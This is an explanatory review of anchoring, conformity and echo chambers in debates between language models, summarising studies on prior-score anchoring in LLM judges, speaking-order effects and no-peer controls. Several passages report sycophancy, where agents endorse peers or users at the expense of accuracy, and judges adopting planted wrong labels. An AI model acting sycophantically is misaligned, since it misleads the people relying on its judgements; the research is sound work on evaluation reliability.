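# Anchoring and echo chambers in debates between language models, and their effect on the final verdict

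## What is a multi-agent debate, and why does independence matter?

In a multi-agent debate, several large language models (LLMs) answer the same question, read one another's answers or arguments, and revise their own over one or more rounds. The debate ends with one verdict, which can be an answer, a score, or a preference between two candidates. Each participant is an agent, and several agents can be copies of one model with different instructions. Developers use debates to solve problems in mathematics or medicine and to evaluate text. When evaluating text, the agents act as LLM judges, which are models that score answers or choose the better of two.

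Researchers have not settled on a definition of multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, had to supply its own. Its definition requires that two or more AI agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single model reflecting on its own answer and feedback that runs in only one direction.

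### One debate, step by step

Suppose five judges are comparing two student essays on whether a town should close its high street to cars. Essay A reads well but gets the key traffic figure wrong, while Essay B is plainer but gets it right. The marking instructions put accuracy first, so B should win.

Each judge first receives the instructions and both essays, then scores each essay and gives reasons without access to the other judges' answers. For the next round, a program gives each judge a prompt containing the task, its own last answer, the other judges' answers, and a request to reconsider. The judges exchange answers only through these prompts, since a language model receives only the text in its prompt. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the judges agree. Finally, a rule turns the last set of answers into a verdict.

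Debate designs differ in how much each agent can read. In 72.2% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, every agent sees every other agent's messages, and 86.1% pass the messages on word for word. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) instead puts three agents in a ring, so that each sees only its own last answer and one neighbour's.

Two papers set the pattern for multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed answering questions by having several instances of a model answer separately, read one another's reasoning, and revise until they reach a common answer. Three months later, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used debate to judge answers and reported closer agreement with human raters than a single judge achieved. Its approach was based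 on the practice of using several human annotators, because one annotator can be biased or erratic.

The hope behind both proposals is that disagreement exposes errors. Two models that make different mistakes will give different answers, which shows where to look, and a model can find its own mistake by reading the other's reasoning. This only works if the models disagree at the start and check each other's reasoning. Du and colleagues already saw debates that converged on a wrong answer.

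### Who speaks when, and who decides

In a simultaneous debate, all agents answer at once in each round and see the others' answers only in the next one. In a round-robin debate, they speak in turn, so later speakers have read the earlier answers from the same round. Chan and colleagues built both, and added the simultaneous version to cancel the effect of speaking order. They also tried a version in which an extra model summarises each round for the agents.

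In a round-robin debate, where judges answer in turn, only the first opinion is independent unless the designer collects blind answers beforehand. With five judges, the last has read four other opinions before writing its own. Motger and colleagues found simultaneous exchange in 47.0% of designs and sequential exchange in 42.4%, so both are common. They also note that early contributions can anchor later reasoning, and that experimenters rarely control the speaking order.

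A smaller design pairs one judge with a critic. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the judge scores two answers and gives reasons. The critic, whose instructions encourage it to differ, reads this, objects, and offers its own assessment. The judge may then revise its judgement or keep it, and its final judgement is the verdict. The paper compared this design with a meta-judge, a model that reads a pool of separately written judgements and either selects one or writes its own conclusion. Since the judges in the pool never reply to each other, a meta-judge is an alternative to debate.

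When several agents share the decision, the designer needs a rule for combining their answers. Under a consensus rule, enough agents must agree on one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes three thresholds: more than 50% agreement, more than 66%, and unanimity. Under a voting rule, the agents can still disagree at the end of the debate, when each casts one vote, ranks the candidate answers, approves as many as it likes, or divides up to 25 points among them. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, uses a mixed rule that requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority once the turns run out. Chan and colleagues don't require consensus, and use a majority vote for comparisons and an average for scores. In other designs, a separate agent reads the debate and decides alone.

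These rules can turn the same opinions into different verdicts. Suppose the debate over the essays ends with the first judge giving A 9 points and B 5, another giving A 8 and B 6, and the other three each giving A 6 and B 7. B wins a vote three to two, but A wins on average score, 7.0 to 6.4. A unanimity rule produces no verdict and requires another round, with the minority now under pressure to give way. If the first judge's opinion is the verdict, A wins whatever the others wrote. The rule therefore also determines how much one confident early score can affect the verdict directly. The first judge has only a fifth of the vote however extreme its scores are, but more extreme scores shift an average further.

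### Anchoring and related effects

The term *anchoring* comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

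A person's own half-finished work can serve as the anchor too. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median guess was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 upwards guessed 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

In a debate, the anchor is an earlier judgement. Unlike the wheel, a peer's score is evidence of a sort, so a judge may be sensible to move some way towards it. Anchoring therefore means the pull of an earlier judgement on a later one beyond what the evidence for it warrants. It can also happen outside a debate. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, point out that a past score often stays in the prompt for the next evaluation, while the people running the system assume that each judgement is independent. Pokharel and Dantu use "anchor" differently, to mean an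 agent's own internal belief as opposed to the pull of the group.

Suppose the judges in the essay example now speak in turn. The first judge gives A 9 points and praises its command of the evidence. The second, which alone would have given A a 5, gives it a 7. If nothing in the first judge's reasons justified the two extra points, the second judge has anchored on the first judge's score. The second judge may also start comparing how confidently the essays handle evidence, and never consider whether the traffic figure is right.

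Chan and colleagues print a transcript that seems to show this second kind of influence. Three agents compare two answers to a question about coping with stress. The first speaker prefers the second answer because it is more detailed, the next replies that the other answer is more concise, and all three then weigh detail against brevity. The group ends on a tie, as the human raters did, so the first speaker may have set the subject of the debate without deciding the verdict. This is a single transcript with nothing to compare it to, and the two answers were so alike that detail was perhaps the obvious thing to discuss. Chan and colleagues list the first speaker's guiding role, and its later refusal to change its position, among the strengths of the method.

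*Inertia* is an agent's tendency to keep the answer it has already stated. In the essay debate, the first judge shows inertia when it keeps its score of 9 after reading a peer's note about the wrong traffic figure.

Now the third judge, which had preferred B, sees two votes for A and switches. This is *conformity* if the judge would not have switched without seeing its peers' answers. A model may also change its answer merely because it is asked to look again, so experimenters use a no-peer control, in which they ask the same agent to reconsider without showing it any peer answer and count how often it changes. Ma and colleagues study a related effect, bandwagon bias, by adding a line to the prompt saying that most people favour one of the answers.

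Conformity can make a judge more or less accurate. The third judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which is a *harmful adoption*. If it had started with A and adopted B from a peer, the adoption would have been *beneficial*. *Sycophancy*, by contrast, means agreeing with another party at the expense of accuracy. A critic is sycophantic if it spots the wrong figure but still endorses the first judge's praise. Sycophancy doesn't require a majority, since the other party can be a single peer or the human user.

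If the remaining judges also follow the votes so far instead of assessing the essays themselves, the panel is *herding*. An early lead can grow into a *cascade* when each new vote strengthens the signal for the next voter.

An *echo chamber* can form without any judge changing sides. Suppose all five judges mildly prefer A from the start because they all run on the same model, which overrates fluent prose. Each then reads four more sets of reasons for liking A, and their scores for A rise from 6 to 9. The exchange would strengthen their shared view whether or not it was right.

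These effects can all produce the same final record, with five judges in favour of A. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a control and the judges' answers from before the exchange.

### What five opinions are worth

The argument for using several judges goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters choose between two options, they are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and none influences another. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

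Let five independent judges each be right 70% of the time. The majority is correct if three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the other four judges instead copy the first, all five votes are identical, and the majority is right only when the first judge is right. That is 70% of the time, the same as with a single judge.

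If one of the five judges copies the first, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, the same as a panel of three independent judges. If two copy, the first judge controls three of the five votes and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as with four copiers.

Copying also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right, once the votes are in, as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the chance that one judge is right, q is 1 − p, and d is the margin of votes. For five independent judges with p = 0.7, a three-to-two verdict is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge alone. A unanimous verdict is right 98.6% of the time, but they reach one in only about 17% of cases. Judges that copy are always unanimous, but their verdict is still right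 only 70% of the time.

The formula also shows when a judge should change its answer. A judge that chose A should switch if two equally accurate, independent peers chose B, because B is then right with probability 0.7. If the second peer copied the first, the judge still receives two votes for B, but there are only two independent opinions, one on each side, and the odds are even.

A debate is designed to give up independence after the first round so that the models can use each other's arguments. On these figures, a debate that ends in one shared answer has to be right more than 84% of the time to beat a simple vote on the opening answers. The threshold is lower with real models because their errors overlap even when no model sees another's work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,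 separately judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

Kohli measured the overlap with a standard formula for effective sample size, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.39 makes nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.21 in a different panel, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. They found a stronger correlation among the most accurate frontier models. Both panels mixed different models, but in 81.5%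 of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, all the agents in a debate run on the same model.

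## Does the first judgement pull later ones towards it?

The simplest case to test is a single judge whose prompt includes an earlier score. The judge has no arguments or peers to respond to, so any change in its scoring comes from the earlier score and the few words around it. In a debate, the earlier judgement also comes with reasons, which makes its effect harder to interpret. Kapetanovic and colleagues studied the single-judge case on a large scale.

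### One judge and an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of competent but unexceptional quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The texts stayed the same throughout. Eight other models then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, using three versions of the prompt:

- The plain version contained the task, the text and the marking criteria.
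- The revision version also described the text as a revision.
- The anchored version described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt, and gave a prior score.

A program drew each prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so the score was unrelated to the quality of the text. The judges could not know this, because the prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier result.

Each model scored each text 100 times with each version, at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). That makes 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. A judge that scores independently should give the same average with all three versions. Most didn't:

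| Model | Change in average score, anchored minus plain | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for seven of the eight models, all except Llama 3.1 8B, though only just for Gemma and the 70B Llama. Claude's shift was the largest but varied greatly across texts, with an interval from −1.14 to −0.25. The small rises in pass rate for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance.

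The smallest Llama moved much more than the other two, so model size doesn't explain the pattern. The kind of text mattered more. Scores fell by only 0.05 on average for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three categories. Code may give a judge more to check for itself, but the experiment didn't test that.

Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether scores fell only because they started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. This was a concern because the texts were fairly good and every prior score was low. In the 60 combinations of model and text where the plain prompt gave an average between 3.0 and 4.5, the score still fell in 50, and the average change was −0.23.

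### Is it the number that pulls?

GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice, and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% once a prior score appeared, and it hardly mattered whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. If a judge blended the prior score with its own assessment, a prior score of 1.0 should lower its score much more than one of 3.9.

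The threshold pattern wasn't a general rule, even for GPT-4.1. On a summary used for another test, the model's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, as it would if the model were blending the prior score with its own judgement. Among the Llama models, only the smallest repeated the threshold pattern, and only partly.

A flat response looks more like a reaction to learning that someone has already rejected the text than a pull towards a number. The design can't separate the two, because every prior score was below the pass mark. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether a high prior score, such as 4.8, would inflate a mediocre text's score. That is the situation in the essay debate, where the first judge's 9 raised the second judge's score.

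The anchored prompt also added a revision notice and an attempt number alongside the score. On the creative text, the revision notice alone accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop, and the attempt number may also have contributed. The experiment had no control prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score, which would have isolated the score's effect.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that showing a judge a score can pull its own score towards it. Li and colleagues gave judges a reference answer with a score from 1 to 5 attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer under evaluation a similar score. A full-mark reference instead produced some of the closest agreement with human raters. But each score level had a different reference answer,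 written to match that level, so the judges could have been reacting to the quality of the reference as well as to its score.

### Warnings, reasoning and wrong labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the earlier score's effect on GPT-4.1's judgement of the summary, and neither reduced it. The earlier score lowered the result by 0.43 points with the ordinary instructions, by 0.63 when the judge had to reason through the criteria step by step before scoring, and by 0.46 when the prompt warned that the metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment".

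The warning stopped the model's score from depending on how low the prior score was, but a prior score still lowered it by about the same amount. The test covered one model and one text, so it shows only that these remedies can fail.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested more broadly whether reasoning reduces anchoring. It compared seven models at increasing amounts of reasoning and found no reduction at any level. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but with so few questions, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

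Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, also ran a test on 441 real samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. Humans had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got about half of them right, and GPT-4.1 then judged them again.

The first test used the 222 samples that the older classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when its prompt left out the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. The revision notice alone made almost no difference here, so the extra metadata in the anchored prompt caused the drop.

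The experimenters planted a wrong label on each of the 219 samples that the older classifier had got right, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 samples that GPT-4.1 classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 to the planted class. Human labels supply the right answers, so these 17 changes count as harmful adoptions.

With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the planted label was present, and only 7 of 163 correct answers flipped to the planted class. The same kind of instruction protected GPT-4.1's labels in one task but not its score in another, so a developer would have to test a warning on the task at hand.

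Every label in this experiment was wrong, so following it could only hurt accuracy. A working system would also pass on correct labels, which might correct some judgements. The results show how far a wrong label can mislead GPT-4.1, but not whether passing labels on would help or harm overall.

### When agents take turns

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared simultaneous with round-robin debate in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they had and ask who was to blame, and chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs and as a trio. Each model chose one of five verdicts, such as "the poster is at fault" or "nobody is". A debate ended as soon as the models agreed, or after four rounds.

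When Claude and GPT answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the dilemmas. Neither had seen the other's answer, so this is roughly how often they agree independently. Nearly 90% of round-robin debates with Claude first ended in the first round. GPT, speaking second, agreed with Claude on many dilemmas where the two would normally have differed.

With GPT first and Claude second, only 40% of debates ended in the first round, well below the 66.1% agreement that the models reached without seeing each other. If anything, reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it, which anchoring can't explain.

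Gemini behaved like GPT. When it answered second, its debates with either of the other models ended in one round about 90% of the time, compared with about 53% when both models answered at the same time.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then fitted a statistical model that accounted for each language model's usual preferences and for the dilemma. Each peer that had already given a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose that verdict by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. In additional debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, its estimate works out to about 0.5, so DeepSeek was less likely to choose a verdict that a peer had already given.

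In simultaneous debates, GPT changed its first verdict far less often than the other two main models. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28.2% and 41.2% of their debates with GPT. But GPT conformed the most when it spoke second in a round-robin.

In a simultaneous debate, GPT gives its own verdict before it reads a peer's, and then tends to stick to it. When GPT speaks second, the only verdict in its prompt is Claude's. So inertia and anchoring in this model may both come from a tendency to stay with the first verdict in its prompt. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

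The first speaker's influence can also fade quickly. In the three-way debates, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with a verdict clearing the poster when GPT spoke first and Claude third, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

These dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the results can't show whether conformity made the verdicts better or worse. Each debate ran only once. The instructions also differed slightly between formats, and Gemini was very sensitive to instructions. Judging alone, it cleared the poster and blamed the other party in about 27% of dilemmas. In the first round of simultaneous debates, before it had seen any other model's answer, it did so in about 51%. Part of its shift in the round-robin debates could therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

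Simulated arguments between copies of one model give a different kind of evidence. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, assigned two agents opposite sides of a question, such as whether museums should be free, and told each to convince the other. In most conditions one agent was also rude or abusive, because the researchers mainly wanted to know how hostility affects a debate. The agent that spoke first won more often than the 50% expected by chance, whichever side it argued:

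| Model | First speaker's win rate arguing in favour | First speaker's win rate arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 24B | 58% | 62% |

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest anchoring and sycophancy as explanations but don't test either. Turn-taking itself could produce some of the lead. If a debate ends when one side gives way, the agent that replies first has the first chance to give way. If each agent gives way with probability *p* on each of its replies, the agent that opened the debate wins with probability 1 / (2 − *p*), which is 53% if *p* is 1/8 and 67% if *p* is 1/2.

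The debates without hostility averaged between 7.7 and 9.5 arguments, which suggests a low *p* and a small lead. But their lengths varied little, so *p* may have been much higher around the point where most of them ended. Without knowing when each side gave way, it is hard to say how much of the first speaker's advantage is left for anchoring to explain.

### Is it the order, or the model that speaks first?

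Much of the gap between 90% and 40% in the moral debates exists because GPT follows an earlier verdict and Claude doesn't, so the whole gap can't be attributed to speaking first. Swapping the two models changes both who opens and who responds. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to measure the same model's influence from both positions.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, varied the speaking order in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They used ten pairings drawn from seven models, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and other subjects. The models in each team took turns speaking for four rounds, then decided by majority vote. The stronger model spoke first in one set of debates and last in the other, while the models, questions and rules stayed the same.

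To measure influence, the researchers asked every model each question outside the debate. For questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed, they then counted how often the debate ended on the stronger model's answer, excluding debates that ended on a third answer.

The stronger model won 79.8% of these disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much smaller effect on accuracy, with teams answering 68.8% of all questions correctly when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The stronger models averaged 62.3% when working alone, so teams did better in either order.

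Order affected influence most when the models were close in ability. This effect shrank by about 0.4 points for each percentage point of difference between the models' accuracies when working alone. A much stronger model could apparently persuade the others even when it went last. The effect of order on accuracy showed no such trend.

This is good evidence that speaking order matters apart from which models take part, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the first judgement. When the stronger model spoke last, it had already read two answers from copies of the same weaker model, so it could have been swayed by the majority as well as by an earlier opinion. Testing a team of two, or having the stronger model speak second, would help separate these effects.

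*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) reports that debates work better when the correct viewpoint comes last, which looks like the opposite result. Xu and colleagues point to a difference in design. That experiment rearranged viewpoints that agents had already written independently, and the last one in the prompt had the most influence. In Xu and colleagues' own debates, the order of speaking changed what the later agents wrote. Both results can be true, so a simultaneous debate isn't free of order effects either, because the program still has to list the peers' answers in some order.

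The influence of an opening statement can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned further to the right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, after ten rounds, attitudes were about the same whoever had started. But these agents had political roles to return to, which a judge comparing essays doesn't have, and the debates were much longer than the four rounds in Xu and colleagues' study.

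In other debates, agents rarely changed their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents finished with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the setting. Having two peers instead of one made no difference. If agents rarely revise their answers, an early judgement mostly influences agents that have not yet answered. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts, but Claude and Gemini changed theirs far more often.

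### When is it right to move?

To tell anchoring from a justified change of mind, one has to know how far a judge should move. Suppose a judge is 75% sure that Essay B is the better one, and then learns that a peer chose Essay A. The peer is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. Two possibilities remain:

- B is better and the peer is wrong: 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225
- A is better and the peer is right: 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175

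The probability that B is better is now 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or about 56%. The judge should become much less confident but still choose B. If the peer were right 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 43% and the judge should switch. With two options and independent mistakes, a judge should switch only when the peer's reliability is higher than the judge's own confidence.

Agents in an ordinary debate seldom know how reliable their peers are, so their responses can't be compared with an exact ideal. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, solved this by telling a model how accurate its adviser was. They first asked the model which of two latitudes was right for a given city and recorded its confidence. They then told it that the adviser, another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given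 the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral condition, they hid the adviser's answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy and calculate the ideal response by the method above.

The experiment also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when there was no opposing advice. Hiding the answer gives the model no new evidence about the city, so this difference comes from inertia, not justified confidence. In the usual debate format, each agent sees its own last answer.

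Gemma favoured its own answer when it could see it, but it also gave opposing advice more weight than the ideal calculation allowed, and more than it gave to advice that agreed with it. Kumaran and colleagues also report both tendencies in GPT-4o and o1-preview. An agent can therefore revise its answer too little because that answer is in view and too much because a peer disagrees, and the final answer depends on which error is larger.

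Another way to separate evidence from anchoring is to change where a number comes from. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a design in which a model estimates a quantity after seeing a high or a low number. In one version the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a reliable reference source. The measure of influence is

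[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the true value is 300, the numbers shown are 450 and 200, and the model answers 330 and 270, the index is about 0.25. A sensible model should score 0 for random numbers and may score higher for numbers from a reliable source. The difference between the two indices shows how far the model takes the source into account, but a model that already knows the answer can reasonably ignore both kinds of number.

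How much a model already knows strongly affects anchoring. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the typical anchoring index for GPT-OSS 120B was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The high index is not clear evidence of bias, because the number in the prompt is the only information available about an invented quantity, and repeating it may be the most reasonable answer. A fair test needs questions whose answers the model partly knows, and the study had not yet run one. Judging an essay is probably a similar case, since the judge has the text but no certain score.

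A model's confidence may also affect its resistance to an anchor more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted an anchor when they were confidently wrong and moved towards it when they were unsure, even if their answers were accurate. In a debate, this would let a confidently wrong model keep its answer and pull an unsure but correct model towards it.

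The single-judge experiment only partly separates anchoring from reasonable use of evidence. The prior scores were random, but the judges had reason to treat them as real, and a low score for an earlier draft is weak evidence that the current version has faults. However, a judge that treated the score as evidence should have reacted more strongly to 1.0 than to 3.9, and GPT-4.1 didn't on the creative text. The clearest sign of anchoring comes from the test with the warning, where the instructions ruled out any use of the prior score and GPT-4.1 still lowered the summary's score by almost half a point.

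In debates, an effect of speaking order doesn't settle whether models are wrong to follow earlier speakers. Even perfectly rational agents can follow the first speakers if they see only one another's choices and not the evidence behind them. Accuracy is a better guide, because a model that gives a peer's answer the right amount of weight should make more mistakes if it is made more resistant.

Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger model, which spoke last, to be less agreeable, and the team's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Instructing it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. On average, the stronger model had therefore been yielding too easily. But when the researchers also made the weaker models more agreeable, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2% even though the stronger model's answer prevailed more often, so some of the weaker models' resistance had been useful.

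## Do agents check a claim before they adopt it?

To check a peer's claim, an agent has to work out whether the claim is true and base its answer on the result. A debate transcript rarely shows whether an agent did this. It shows that the agent changed its answer after reading its peers' responses, but the change may have had nothing to do with them.

In an extreme case reported in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), three copies of Qwen3.6-27B debated factual questions. Across these debates, 648 agents had the right answer in the first round. Of these, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Counting only the lost right answers would have made this look like severe conformity. Ni and Zou couldn't explain the switches.

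### How often do answers change anyway?

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured how much of a model's apparent conformity depends on having a peer. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing their own answer and some inserted text. In most conditions, the text was six lines asserting an answer. When the asserted answer was wrong, it was the wrong option the model had rated most likely.

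| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers that the models dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% |
| The right answer six times, with no speaker | 25.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer six times, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

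Lines attributed to an expert panel were very persuasive, but most of that effect remained when the same lines had no speaker. Lines attributed to numbered people were less persuasive than those with no speaker.

The models also dropped a quarter of their right answers when the inserted lines repeated those same answers. They can't have been following the inserted lines in these cases, so extra text in the prompt seems to make these models change their answers regardless of its content.

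A model may reasonably treat a claim as evidence even when it has no named speaker. But in a separate test on two of the models, the prompt described the six lines as coming from an unrelated random string, and the models still dropped 52.0% of their right answers. A model that checked the claim, or even considered its source, should have ignored it.

Larger models may do better, although among the three Qwen models the larger ones were more susceptible.

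### GPT-4o with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built a no-peer control into a debate. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question. Each agent then answered again under three conditions:

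- With no peers, the agent saw its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider.
- With peer answers only, it also saw what the other four agents had answered.
- With peer reasoning, it saw the other agents' answers and their full reasoning.

The three conditions were separate calls that started from the same first answer. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases with no peers, 46.8% with peer answers, and 50.6% with peer reasoning. Most of the changes seen in an ordinary debate could therefore have happened without input from peers.

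In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. In another 487, it did so only after reading their reasoning.

The 29.3% probably overstates the peers' influence, because the control was a single call and GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. On a different set of questions, pairs of identical calls gave different answers 22.4% of the time. Some of the 960 agents might therefore have changed their answers if they had reconsidered alone a second time.

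A more cautious estimate subtracts the changes that random variation could explain. In 1,094 cases the agent changed its answer after seeing peer answers but not when alone, and in 581 cases it changed only when alone. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of each, so seeing peer answers added a net 513 cases, about 10% of the total. This estimate could be too low if seeing peer answers also made some agents less likely to change their answers.

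Seeing peer answers may have made Qwen3-Plus less likely to change its own. It changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, but only 47.8% after seeing peer answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed just 11.9% alone. Among answers that a model kept when it reconsidered alone, the published counts imply that DeepSeek adopted a peer's answer in about 22% of cases and Qwen in about 39%. Because baselines differ between models, each experiment needs its own control without peer answers.

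The wording of the control prompt also matters. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

### Do agents move towards the truth?

Of the 960 agents that adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong. The other 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. Adoption helped only slightly more often than it hurt, but 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when alone had no peer with the right answer.

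Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong and had at least one right peer. They also took into account how many peers shared the agent's own answer, because an isolated agent is more likely to switch:

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer, peer answers only | The same, with peer reasoning | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, peer answers only | The same, with peer reasoning |
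|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

After adjusting for these differences in support, beneficial adoption was more common than harmful adoption by 8.8 percentage points with peer answers and 8.3 points with peer reasoning. Both 95% intervals exclude zero.

The bottom row, where three peers agree with the agent and one disagrees, gives the clearest sign that an answer's correctness matters apart from how many peers support it. The agent adopted the dissenter's answer 6.3% of the time when that answer was wrong and 18.9% of the time when it was right. The agents that switched to a right answer may have worked out that it was right. However, the two rates come from different questions, and agents may hold wrong answers less firmly to begin with.

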